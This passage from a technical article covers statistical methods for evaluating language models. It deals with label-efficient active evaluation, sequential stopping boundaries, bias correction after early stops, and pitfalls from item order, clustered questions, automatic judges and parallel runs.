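Suppose the pool has 1,000 items and the model has answered 78 of the first 100 correctly. The predictions for the other 900 add up to 738 correct answers. The first term is (78 + 738)/1,000 = 81.6%, which is the best guess of the model's accuracy on the whole pool before the next result.

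The second term corrects the guess. Suppose the next item has a predicted score of 0.6 and the evaluator selected it with probability 1/600, compared with 1/900 under random selection. If the model gets it right, the correction is 0.4/1.67, or 24 points, and the signal is 105.6%. If the model gets it wrong, the correction is −36 points and the signal is 45.6%. A single signal is a poor estimate and can even exceed 100%, but the errors cancel on average. Each remaining item has probability q of being selected next and, if selected, adds its prediction error divided by N × q, so its average contribution is its prediction error divided by N. Added up over all remaining items, these contributions exactly offset the error in the first term. For example, if the model would get 722 of the 900 remaining items right, the first term is 1.6 points too high and the correction averages −1.6 points.

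Bad predictions make the signal noisier but don't bias it. The guarantee holds as long as the evaluator fixes the predictions beforehand, bases each choice only on earlier results, and divides by the selection probability actually used.

A tiny q would make the correction enormous, so CELEUS sets a floor on q. Every remaining item keeps at least 40% of the probability it would have under random selection, so no prediction error counts more than 2.5 times. The evaluator distributes the other 60% of the probability according to how wrong each prediction is likely to be. In six test settings, the 40% floor required at most 5% more items than the best floor tried.

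All this concerns accuracy on the pool. To extend the result to the population, the method sets aside half of its 5% error allowance for the gap between the two. The method is clearly meant for large pools, such as those of 68,000 to 128,000 items in its main tests, where this adds only 0.4 to 0.6 points either way. In the running example, halving the 2.5% allowance in the same way would add the 4.7 points mentioned earlier. A model would then need at least 847 right answers after running the whole pool, compared with 825 for the single-look test.

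### How many labels CELEUS saves

The main tests used the benchmarks SST-2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative), MMLU and AG News (classifying news stories by topic). The table gives the median number of labels each method needed before its interval was 5 points wide. A label here is the reference answer or human judgement needed to score the model's output.

| | SST-2 | MMLU | AG News |
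|---|---|---|---|
| Standard e-process, random items | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| CELEUS signal, random items, no predictions | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| Full CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard e-process. But the version in the middle row, which neither predicts scores nor chooses items, saved 37% to 46%. This saving is hard to explain because, with random items, no predictions and only a few per cent of the pool evaluated, the signal is almost the same as the raw score, so this version has nearly the same information as the standard e-process. The difference probably comes from how the two methods set their bets. In a further test on toxic text, the middle version had no advantage, needing 765 labels against 745.5 for the standard e-process.

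The middle row is a better baseline for judging predictions and selection, which together saved 18% of the labels on SST-2, 37% on MMLU and 30% on AG News. A separate experiment varied the quality of each independently. Much better predictions cut the number of labels by 77% to 84% on SST-2 and 45% to 77% on MMLU. Replacing random selection with selection based on the true prediction errors, which no real evaluator knows, cut it by 33% to 52% on SST-2 and 20% to 67% on MMLU. Good predictions mattered more than good selection, as in the example with easy and hard items.

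Checking the results only once, at a planned sample size, may still need fewer labels than CELEUS. CELEUS needed 2,422 labels to test Mixtral, which got 10.4% of the SST-2 items wrong. An ordinary interval from a fixed random sample would need about 1,250 for the same width and division of the allowance. In this case, being able to stop at any time added more labels than the predictions and selection saved.

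### What a count of labels leaves out

CELEUS uses the tested model's outputs on the entire pool to predict its scores and choose its items. On MMLU, the model has to answer all 115,700 questions before the evaluator looks up the first of the 3,242 labels. The standard e-process needs answers only to the 8,144 questions it labels.

By the total-cost formula in *CELEUS*, this is worthwhile only if a label costs much more than a model run. On MMLU, the method saves 4,902 labels but requires 107,556 extra runs, so a label has to cost at least 22 times as much as a run. The figure is about 16 for SST-2 and 12 for AG News. Labels easily cost enough when a doctor judges short answers, but not in an agent benchmark where a run may cost several dollars and an automatic test grades the result.

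This method also requires running the smaller model that helps with selection, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters in these tests. The calculations between items took up to half a second each, compared with 0.03 seconds for the standard e-process. If all model outputs are already available, these calculations save more computing time than they use once a label takes more than about 1 to 3 milliseconds of computing time to produce, so they hardly matter if people do the grading.

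### Using other models' results, with a fixed budget

An evaluator can avoid running the tested model on the whole pool by predicting its scores from earlier models' results. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) do this in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* with a method called Factorized Active Querying. The method uses past results to learn a short list of numbers for each question, which roughly describes the abilities the question calls for, and a matching list for each model. The two lists together give the probability that the model answers the question correctly. A new model starts with the average of the earlier models' lists, and the method updates the new model's list after every answer.

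The estimate again combines predictions with weighted corrections. Early on, the method favours questions that reveal most about the new model's abilities. Later it favours questions with uncertain outcomes, drawing each with a probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance of a right answer. This rule gives 31% hard items in the earlier example. Typically, 5% of the draws are purely random, so every question keeps some chance of selection.

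Wu and colleagues took 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, trained the method on the older half and tested it on the newer half. With complete past results, the method matched the precision of a random sample four to five times as large. On the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions chosen by the method gave about the same precision as 7,500 random ones. The method also did 1.8 to 2.4 times as well as the best competing method, which the researchers picked after seeing the test results to avoid understating the competition.

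The gain shrinks when fewer past results are available, and it was modest with only 0.1% of them. For a benchmark with no past results, the method used what it had learned from another benchmark, and each question it chose was worth at most 1.32 randomly chosen questions. The counts also exclude the extra questions that evaluators run on other models to tune the method's settings.

The 95% guarantee holds only if the number of questions is fixed in advance. It is approximate, and becomes more accurate as that number grows. In the tests, coverage stayed close to 95%. An evaluator who stops when the interval looks narrow enough loses the guarantee, as with any ordinary interval.

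A guarantee that doesn't rely on the approximation can give a very wide margin of error when the weights are large. If 5% of draws are random, a prediction error may count up to 20 times. Wu and colleagues calculate that in that case a standard worst-case bound would give a margin of 157 percentage points either way after 1,200 questions, which is wider than the full 0% to 100% range of accuracy.

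### When random items do better

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for a version of this approach that allows stopping at any time. They kept the predictions made from past results and used them to bet against each possible accuracy. They compared four ways of choosing questions: at random, by how fast each question should make the stake grow, and by two rules that combine this growth with improving the predictions. The bets still used the predictions when questions were chosen at random.

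No selection rule was best for every kind of model, and random selection was competitive throughout when the evaluator bet on a weighted signal like the one in CELEUS. Hsu and Shekhar give two reasons.

One risk is that a method that learned from older models may wrongly predict which questions will be difficult for a new one, and so choose items badly. In the tests, the past models averaged 26% accuracy, and the intervals narrowed more slowly for new models that were much more accurate than that or had an unusual pattern of strengths.

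The other reason would remain even with perfect predictions. Selection that concentrates on a few questions leaves the others with very low probabilities, and the evaluator has to bet cautiously in case one of those comes up with a large weight. The stake must never become negative, so the largest permitted bet that accuracy is above m is

λ = 1 / (m + 1/f)

where f is the lowest selection probability as a fraction of the probability under random selection. This puts a limit on how fast the stake can grow. The last column below gives the fewest items, on average, in which a stake against 80% can reach 40 if the model's accuracy on the pool is 85% and every prediction is perfect:

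| Lowest probability, relative to random selection | Largest bet | Fewest items on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (random items) | 0.556 | 135 |
| 40% (as in CELEUS) | 0.303 | 245 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 1,540 |

The bet on 85% described earlier needs about 440 random items and no predictions. With a floor of 5%, an evaluator with perfect predictions would still need more than three times as many items.

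The experiments support this. In one set, Hsu and Shekhar gave the method the true probability of a right answer for every question, so prediction errors could not affect the results. When the evaluator bet on the weighted signal, choosing questions for fast growth was much slower than choosing them at random.

A second kind of bet does not use the weights. It compares the probability of each answer under the predictions with its probability under the closest set of predictions whose average equals the accuracy being tested. This method was usually faster when the predictions were the true probabilities, but its performance dropped more when they were wrong.

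These results are preliminary. The experiments used simulated models on only 500 questions, and the more realistic ones had 16 runs per setting. The software also checks a few hundred possible accuracies instead of all of them. Hsu and Shekhar say this shortcut does not in general preserve the guarantee. The limit on bet size, however, follows from arithmetic and applies to any anytime-valid test that bets on signals weighted in this way.

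An evaluator with good predictions could therefore start by using them while still drawing items at random, which keeps every weight at 1 and allows large bets. Also using them to choose items makes most sense for a team that tests many similar models on one large pool and can check, on models it has already run in full, that selection saves anything. Selection helps little in the running example, because even the best selection from a pool of only 1,000 items leaves a standard error of about 1.3 points for population accuracy.

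## What to report after an early stop

Evaluators usually publish a model's score along with the verdict. A stopping rule limits how often the verdict is wrong, but it can still make the score misleading. Under Pocock's boundary, a model passes at the first look only if it answers at least 174 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 87%. A model with a true accuracy of 82% passes at that look only about 4% of the time, but when it does, its published score is at least five points too high. Its certificate is still correct, because its true accuracy is above the required 80%.

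### How far off the score is

For a model with a true accuracy of 85%, the step-by-step binomial calculation gives these results:

| Items at the end | Chance of ending there | Average reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 88.2% |
| 400 | 31% | 85.9% |
| 600 | 24% | 84.8% |
| 800 | 11% | 84.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 83.2% |

The later scores are too low because an evaluation only lasts that long if the model has done badly so far. Over all five looks, the average reported score is 85.8%, or 0.8 points too high.

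The ordinary 95% interval has a similar problem. Its coverage over all five looks is still about 95% for this model if the evaluator uses the Wilson version, but coverage is only 90% when the evaluation stops at the first look, and every interval that misses then lies above the true accuracy. The ordinary interval can also contradict the verdict. It lies wholly above 80% for the earlier model that failed under Pocock's boundary with 828 right answers.

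### Intervals that allow for the looks

Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull developed repeated confidence intervals in the 1980s. At each look, the evaluator builds the usual interval but replaces 1.96 with that look's cut-off, which is 2.413 for five Pocock looks. The 95% guarantee covers all five intervals at once, as with a confidence sequence. The guarantee therefore holds however the evaluator decided to stop, as Robertson, Burnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I*.

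A repeated interval is always consistent with the verdict if it uses the same boundary, but it is wider than an ordinary fixed-sample interval, by about 23% with Pocock's cut-off. With O'Brien–Fleming, it is very wide at early looks because the cut-offs are high there.

A narrower interval is possible if the evaluator followed the stopping rule. To compute it, the evaluator ranks all possible outcomes by how strongly they support an accuracy above 80%. The usual choice, stagewise ordering, ranks any pass at an earlier look above any pass at a later one, and ranks results at the same look by score. The p-value is then the chance that a model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% gets a result ranked at least as high as the one observed.

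Suppose a model gets 171 of the first 200 items right, which is too few to pass, and then reaches 344 out of 400, which is enough. A model at exactly 80% has a 0.64% chance of passing at the first look and about a 0.07% chance of failing there and then reaching at least 344. The p-value is the sum of these, about 0.7%, while an ordinary test that ignored the first look would give 0.1%. The evaluator gets an interval by repeating the calculation for other accuracies and keeping those the result doesn't reject.

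An ordered interval's guarantee holds only if the evaluator followed the stopping rule. A repeated interval remains valid even if the evaluator stopped for another reason, such as running out of money. Robertson and colleagues also warn that, for right-or-wrong outcomes, an ordered interval can be wider than necessary and can disagree with the test.

### Correcting the score

The same ordering gives a median-unbiased estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. It is the accuracy at which there is a 50% chance of getting a result ranked at least as high as the observed one.

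Other estimates aim to be right on average. One subtracts the expected bias from the score. Since the bias depends on the unknown true accuracy, the evaluator looks for an accuracy that, added to its own bias, gives the observed score. Another is exactly unbiased and starts from the score on the first 200 items, which is fair because every evaluation runs them. The evaluator replaces that score with its average over all the ways the model could have reached the same final result under the rule. For the model with 344 right answers out of 400, the methods give approximately:

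| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 82.3% to 89.1% |
| Repeated interval | | 81.3% to 89.7% |
| Stagewise ordering | 85.5% | 81.3% to 88.9% |
| Bias subtracted | 85.2% | |
| Exactly unbiased | 85.1% | |

The corrections are small, and the estimates vary slightly more or less than the ordinary score, depending on the design. More importantly, three of these methods usually leave a first-look score unchanged. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) treats all its overall estimates this way. A model that stops at the first look with 176 out of 200 still gets 88%, and the methods compensate by lowering the scores of models that stop later. This corrects the average but does little to help a reader who has a single first-look score.

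A conditional estimate corrects that score by finding the true accuracy that would produce it, on average, among evaluations that stop at the first look. For 176 correct out of 200, the estimate is about 84%, four points below the observed score. For 175, it is below 80%, the threshold that the model has just passed. One correct answer more or less changes the estimate this much because nearly all models that pass at the first look have similar scores, whatever their true accuracy.

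Robertson, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II*, measured these trade-offs in 100,000 simulated trials based on a real one, which compared a cannabis extract with a placebo for muscle stiffness. It had two looks and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. Among the 31% of simulated trials that stopped early, the intervals performed as follows:

| Interval | Coverage | Width relative to ordinary |
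|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7% | 1 |
| Stagewise ordering | 93.0% | 1.04 |
| Repeated | 99.5% | 1.48 |
| Conditional | 97.0% | 2.99 |
| Conditional, restricted | 97.0% | 1.08 |

At a first look, the first two intervals differ only in how they estimate the standard error. The conditional interval included zero in 82% of these trials, even though a benefit had just been declared in all of them. The restricted conditional interval avoids this by leaving out true effects that would make such an early stop very unlikely. In the running example, it leaves out accuracies below about 81.5%, because models that accurate pass at the first look less than 2.5% of the time. The restricted interval seems best for describing a single early stop, provided the evaluator followed the stopping rule.

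Few medical researchers use any of these corrections. Robertson and colleagues cite a review in which only 3 of 46 trials that stopped early disclosed a bias correction. They recommend publishing an adjusted estimate alongside the ordinary one and naming the main estimate in advance, so that researchers can't pick the more flattering one.

An evaluator who needs an accurate score can also run a fixed number of new items after issuing the certificate and report the score on those alone. This score is unbiased, but with 200 items its standard error is about 2.5 points. Running all 1,000 items regardless of the verdict also gives an unbiased score, but it saves no items.

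### The dispute over trials that stopped early

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel et al., 2010) compared 91 medical trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that had not. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others (95% interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the estimated reduction in risk was 20% in the other trials, it would typically be 43% in the stopped ones.

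The difference was largest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. After the researchers accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference. A proper boundary limits false claims of benefit, but it doesn't prevent early results from overstating the benefit.

Several statisticians objected to the comparison in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, an exchange of letters in the medical journal JAMA. Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010) argued that it sorts trials by their results and then finds that the results differ. The same thing happens in the running example, where the same 85% model averages 88.2% in evaluations that stop at the first look and 83.2% in those that reach 1,000 items. The five-point gap doesn't measure the bias of either group.

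Goodman and colleagues added that averaging all the trials removes nearly all the bias, while leaving out the stopped ones creates it. For the 85% model, each batch of 200 items adds 170 right answers on average, regardless of why the evaluator ran it. If many evaluators test the model under the same rule and pool their results, total right answers divided by total items approaches 85%. Averaging the published scores without weights gives 85.8%, because a lucky 200-item run counts as much as a full 1,000-item run. Keeping only the evaluations that reached 1,000 items gives 83.2%.

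Schou and Marschner (2013), in *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping*, reached the same conclusion by simulating meta-analyses. The pooled estimates were essentially unbiased when they included the trials that stopped early, but could be substantially too low when they left those trials out. Law, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing precision-weighted bias as a performance measure*, propose judging a design by its bias after weighting each result by the information it contains. Their example is a trial of a treatment with no effect, which stops halfway if the result so far is positive. On average, trials that stop overestimate the effect by some amount B, and trials that continue underestimate it by B/2. The trials that continue contain twice the data, so the weighted errors cancel.

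Analysts combining benchmark scores often weight each score by one over its squared standard error. When accuracy is above 50%, scores that are high by chance have smaller standard errors and so get more weight. Law and colleagues found that this weighting produces some bias even in trials with no early stopping. For an accuracy p and n items, the bias is roughly (2p − 1)/n, which at 85% accuracy is 0.35 points for 200 items and 0.07 points for 1,000. Weighting by the number of items avoids this problem.

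In their reply, Bassler and colleagues also compared the stopped trials with all trials pooled, and the ratio was still 0.85. This supports their warning, which the critics largely accepted, about reading a stopped trial on its own. It doesn't show that the pooled result is biased, because trials selected for good results should look better than the average.

*Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* notes, however, that pooling can fail in practice if disappointing trials go unpublished, or if an early success discourages further trials that would correct it.

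### What this means for leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks individual results, so there is usually nothing to pool. Suppose it lists a model with a true accuracy of 85%, whose evaluation stopped at the first look, and a model with a true accuracy of 87%, which was tested on all 1,000 items. Their expected scores are 88.2% and 87%, so the weaker model will often rank higher. Showing the number of items next to each score warns readers but doesn't correct the order.

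A leaderboard could instead rank every model on the same fixed set of items, such as the first 200, and use any further results only for certification. This ranking is noisier but doesn't favour models that stopped early. If 200 items are too few to distinguish the models, ranking them requires longer runs of equal length.

Averaging over benchmarks doesn't remove the bias from early stopping if each benchmark has its own stopping rule. If a model's expected score is 0.8 points too high on each of 20 benchmarks, its expected average is also 0.8 points too high, even though averaging reduces random error. Full and early-stopped runs also shouldn't go into an unweighted average when one model is tested repeatedly. Discarding the early-stopped runs would be worse, since only the runs that started badly would remain.

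Certification creates a risk like the one in medicine. Once a model is certified, nobody may want to pay for another evaluation, so a first score that was too high by chance may never be corrected.

### A record that others can check

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a reporting guideline for medical trials, asks researchers to say why a trial stopped, who made the decision and which outside factors affected it. An evaluator needs to publish the same information, along with enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. For the model that passed with 344 out of 400, the record might contain:

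| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Population accuracy exceeds 80% |
| Error allowance | 2.5% over the whole evaluation |
| Planned looks | After 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 items |
| Boundary | Pocock: 174, 340, 504, 668 and 831 right answers |
| Item order | Version of the item pool, shuffling code and random seed |
| Model and grading | Model version, settings, prompts and grading rules |
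| Results | Every item run, with its answer and grade |
| Reason for stopping | Reached the boundary at the second look |
| Number of items run | 400 |

The random seed is the number that starts the computer's shuffling, so the same seed and code reproduce the same order. If the evaluator used earlier results to choose items, the record must also include the probability of each choice, because readers need it to check an interval from a method like the one in *CELEUS*.

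An auditor can then check the certificate in five steps:

1. Calculate the chance that a model at exactly 80% reaches the boundary at any of the five looks. It is a little over 2%, so the plan keeps to its allowance.
2. Shuffle the item pool with the recorded seed and confirm that the first 400 items match the log, with none missing or replaced.
3. Grade the saved answers again and count the right ones at each look.
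4. Compare the counts with the boundary. The first, 171, is below 174, so the evaluator was right to continue. The second, 344, is above 340, so they were right to stop and certify.
5. Recalculate the published figures, here a stagewise p-value of about 0.7% and a repeated interval from 81.3% to 89.7%.

These steps confirm that the published run followed its plan, but the evaluator may have written the plan afterwards or discarded other runs. The evaluator can show that the plan came first by depositing it with a third party before testing begins. Discarded runs are harder to detect, but the company that hosts the model may have usage logs that reveal them.

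The evaluator could also have tried several seeds. Suppose a model has already answered all 1,000 items and got 800 right. Fewer than one in 200 random orders would reach Pocock's boundary, but someone who tried 1,000 seeds would very probably find one that did. The evaluator can prevent this by taking the seed from a public random number, such as a lottery result, drawn after they deposit the plan and before the model answers any items.

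## How real benchmarks break the assumptions

Most of the cut-offs described so far assume that the items are independent random draws from the population and that every grade is correct. Benchmarks often satisfy neither assumption, and evaluators don't always follow their own plans.

### Item order

Suppose a benchmark file lists its 200 easiest items first. A model gets 95% of those right and 75% of the other 800, so its overall accuracy is 79% and it should fail. But after 200 items it has about 190 right answers. Pocock's boundary requires only 174, so the model almost always passes at the first look. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires 186, which the model still reaches about 92% of the time. If the items came in random order, it would pass Pocock's boundary less than 1% of the time.

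If a benchmark lists its easy items first, an evaluator can't tell from the results, because the evaluation stops before it reaches the hard items. The evaluator can check for this by taking an older model's results on the full benchmark and comparing its accuracy on successive blocks of 200 items in file order. If the order is random, two blocks should rarely differ by more than about 8 points.

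Shuffling fixes this, but the evaluator has to turn it on. Pilditch says stopping is valid only if items come in random order, and notes that Inspect does not shuffle by default. UK AISI's *Options*, part of Inspect's documentation, lists the item limit and shuffling as separate settings. An evaluator who sets only a limit of 200 will presumably get the first 200 items in the file.

Deliberate selection can distort the score just as much. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) had a language model pick the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that looked hardest. Failures made up 53.0% of the results on those tasks, compared with 27.4% on randomly chosen ones. The researchers wanted to find failures early, but a success rate from such a sample would be about 26 points too low.

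The best method tested for estimating the success rate sorted tasks into categories and took one from each in turn. With 100 of the 500 tasks, it came within 0.8 points of one agent's full score, while a random sample would typically miss by two or three. But because the selection isn't random, nobody can calculate how often the estimate will be far off. Drawing at random within each category, in proportion to its size, should keep much of the benefit and allows a proper margin of error.

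### Questions that share a passage

Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so five such questions tell the evaluator less than five unrelated ones. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per passage and ρ is the intra-passage correlation, which is 0 if sharing a passage makes no difference and 1 if the model always gets a passage's questions all right or all wrong.

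With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 1,000 questions give about as much information as 455 independent ones. The true standard error is √2.2, or 1.48, times the figure calculated by assuming independence. A calculated z of 1.96 is therefore only 1.32 true standard errors, and a single look with a nominal 2.5% error rate has a true rate of about 9%. With five Pocock looks, each adding whole passages, the true rate is about 13%.

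Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column shows what the ratio would do to a single-look test:

| Benchmark | True standard error relative to the usual formula | True error rate of a nominal 2.5% test |
|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (reading) | 1.10 | 4% |
| MGSM (mathematics, each question in ten languages) | 1.88 | 15% |
| DROP (reading) | 3.05 | 26% |

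The MGSM figure implies a correlation of about 0.28, so 0.3 is realistic. Much weaker correlations also matter if the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of 25 prompts per group with a correlation of 0.1, where the design effect is 3.4.

Clustering is easy to see in the data. If the questions were independent, a model with 80% accuracy would get all five right on 33% of passages. With a correlation of 0.3, it would get all five right on about half.

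The simplest fix is to treat each passage as the sampling unit. The evaluator draws whole passages at random, records the share of right answers on each, and computes the standard error from the spread of those shares. With 200 passages in the running example, the standard error is about 1.9 points instead of 1.3, and the single-look cut-off rises from 82.5% to about 83.7%.

The first look then has only 40 passages, rather few for estimating the spread. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and reports that nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20 groups have true error rates of 8% to 12%. Using the t distribution, which allows for the uncertain spread, raises Pocock's cut-off at the first look from 2.41 to about 2.52. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested this kind of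 adjustment on simulated texts, about 30 from each of 20 people. Correcting for the design effect gave 93.0% coverage, and adding the t correction raised it to 94.7%.

An evaluator can get more information from the early looks by shuffling individual questions instead of passages. The first 200 questions then come mostly from different passages and provide as much information as about 161 independent ones. All 1,000 still provide only as much as 455, so the first look comes after 20% of the questions but 35% of the information. Alpha spending can account for this if t is the share of effective items. Perini and colleagues make a similar adjustment for A/B tests, where the same users contribute data on consecutive days.

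None of this applies if the evaluator draws each question independently from the whole population. As *GYROval* points out, whether a correction is needed depends on how the questions were sampled, not just on whether they are correlated.

### Repeated runs of one item

Repeated answers to one question form a group too. The evaluator should average them into one score per question and compute the standard error from those averages.

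Miller works through a case where the chance of a right answer ranges uniformly from 0% to 100% across items. Running each item K times multiplies the variance of the score by (1 + 2/K)/3. Ten runs of 200 items reduce the variance to 40% of its single-run value, which makes the 2,000 answers worth about 500 answers to different items. Treating them as 2,000 independent answers would make the standard error half what it should be. If unused items are available, adding them improves precision more than rerunning the old ones. For example, 400 items run once give a more precise score than 200 run twice.

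A report also has to be clear about what it counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a safety test of Claude 2 with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Anthropic reported four prompts with a harmful response. The rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate it because the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

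Keeping the best of several runs measures whether a model succeeds at least once, rather than how often it succeeds. A model that succeeds on 60% of attempts at every item will succeed at least once in two attempts on 84% of them. Inspect offers both the maximum and the mean as ways to combine runs. The maximum is a legitimate measure if the certificate identifies it. Rerunning only the failed items has the same effect on the score and is much easier to do by accident.

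### Pools that run out

An evaluator who only wants to certify accuracy on the pool itself can use lower cut-offs, because the uncertainty disappears as the pool runs out. For a pool of N items, the usual standard error shrinks by a factor of

√((N − n)/(N − 1))

The table compares the two claims for a pool of 1,000. The pool cut-offs divide the 2.5% allowance equally among the first four looks, because the last look can't be wrong.

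| Items | Standard error, population | Standard error, pool | Pocock cut-off, population | Cut-off, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 points | 2.5 points | 174 | 173 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 340 | 336 |
| 600 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 504 | 497 |
| 800 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 668 | 654 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0 | 831 | 801 |

Methods for sampling without replacement assume that a model always gives the same answer to the same item. The gain from using them is small at first and large near the end. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) found the same pattern for intervals that allow stopping at any time. For one common type of bound, the advantage is negligible until the sample is well above √N, or about 32 items when N is 1,000. In the paper's main example, 61 draws from an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls were enough to conclude that green was in the majority.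 *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2026) narrows the intervals further for a sample size fixed in advance.

Ignoring the pool's size is usually safe, though it wastes samples. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 that his standard bound for independent draws also holds for draws without replacement, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) recounts.

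Using the pool cut-offs for a claim about the population is a dangerous mistake. A model whose population accuracy is exactly 80% gets 801 or more items right in about 49% of randomly drawn pools. An evaluator would therefore wrongly certify it as "above 80%" on new tasks about half the time, rather than 2.5% of the time. CELEUS avoids this by splitting the error allowance.

### Unequal datasets and small batches

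Many benchmarks, like the vision-language leaderboard described earlier, average several datasets and give each the same weight. Suppose three datasets have 700, 200 and 100 items, and a model gets 95% of the largest right and 60% of each of the others. It has 845 right answers out of 1,000, enough to pass the single-look test, but its benchmark score is only 71.7%.

An evaluator can use the right average and still get its standard error wrong. If accuracy is 80% on all three datasets, the standard error of the average is 1.7 points, compared with 1.3 for a plain tally. Using the smaller figure would give a false certification rate of about 7% from a single look. The smallest dataset again limits precision, since its 100 items alone contribute 1.3 points to the standard error of the average.

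The evaluator should compute a standard error for each dataset and combine them. Taking equal numbers of items from each dataset early on also helps. After 100 items from each, the evaluator has used 30% of the items but has 55% of the information the full evaluation would provide.

The normal approximation also fails, as described earlier, when an early look covers very few items. Anglin found that the ordinary interval's coverage was often below 90% for accurate classifiers with fewer than 50 test cases, and sometimes 60% or lower. Suppose the evaluator adds a look after 20 items, uses Pocock's cut-off of 2.413, and computes the standard error from the observed accuracy. A score of 19 out of 20 then gives a z of 3.1, which passes. A model with 80% accuracy scores 19 or 20 about 7% of the time, although Pocock's boundary allows less than 1% at that look. That model has a 1.2% chance of a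 perfect score under the binomial distribution, so not even a perfect score on 20 items should pass.

### Automatic judges

A stopping rule controls luck in the draw of items. It does nothing about a judge that grades them wrongly.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers: its sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. The judged accuracy is then, on average,

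true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the judge overrates models below 75% accuracy and underrates better ones. A model with 80% accuracy appears to have 78%, so in the running example this judge would mainly reduce the test's power. If the sensitivity were 98%, the same model would appear to have 84.4%. It would then wrongly pass the single-look test about 95% of the time instead of 2.5%, and running more items would raise that rate further.

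Nothing in the judged scores reveals this. People have to grade a sample of the answers as well, and the evaluator can then reverse the formula:

corrected accuracy = (judged accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction removes the bias but adds noise, because the two rates are estimates. Suppose the second judge grades 1,000 answers and people grade another 200. The corrected accuracy has a standard error of about 3.0 points, compared with 2.8 for the 200 human grades alone, so the judge's grades make the estimate slightly less precise. A method called PPI++ uses both sources better. It adjusts the average human grade according to how the judge's pass rate differs between the two sets of answers. In this example its standard error is about 2.1 points, which would take about 375 human grades to match without the judge.

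To save labels, an evaluator might measure the judge's error rates once and use them for every model. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests this with two models on MMLU-Pro. It compares values of Youden's J, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge had a J of 0.64 for the first model and 0.67 for the second on mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 on biology. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one.

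For a sequential test, people should therefore grade a random share of every batch from the model under test. The error in a single calibration set measured at the start would affect every look and wouldn't shrink as items accumulate. Asking the judge several times can't replace human grading, because repetition doesn't reduce the judge's systematic errors. Its repeated judgements of one answer are also correlated, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to them as well.

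### Late results

UK AISI's *Early Stopping* explains that Inspect decides whether to skip an item just before the item starts and records the score when it finishes. By default, Inspect runs up to ten items in parallel, so up to nine others may still be running when a result crosses the boundary.

Those nine late results can bring the tally back below the cut-off. The certificate remains valid, because the error calculation covers every evaluation that crosses the cut-off, including those that later fall back. The evaluator should publish the late results but can't choose afterwards between the tallies with and without them, because certifying when either one passes adds another look at the data.

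Running shuffled tasks in parallel can also make the order of results non-random. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, and that a success takes 10 minutes while a failure runs until a 60-minute limit. If the evaluator checks accuracy when 200 tasks have finished, most of the tasks still running will be failures. With ten tasks running at a time, the observed accuracy averages about 82%. With a hundred at a time, the observed accuracy is 100%, because the first 200 tasks finish within 40 minutes, before any failure reaches the time limit.

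Each look should therefore cover fixed positions in the shuffled order. The evaluator waits until the first 200 items have all finished, and counts timeouts as failures. The evaluator should also decide in advance how to handle crashed runs, since hard tasks may crash more often.

### Delays and updates

Perini and colleagues point out that delaying a launch after a success signal, unlike ignoring a signal to abandon, doesn't raise the false positive rate, but it does give up the time that early stopping was supposed to save. They suggest an automated agent that would postpone a decision only if a prespecified data-quality check fails.

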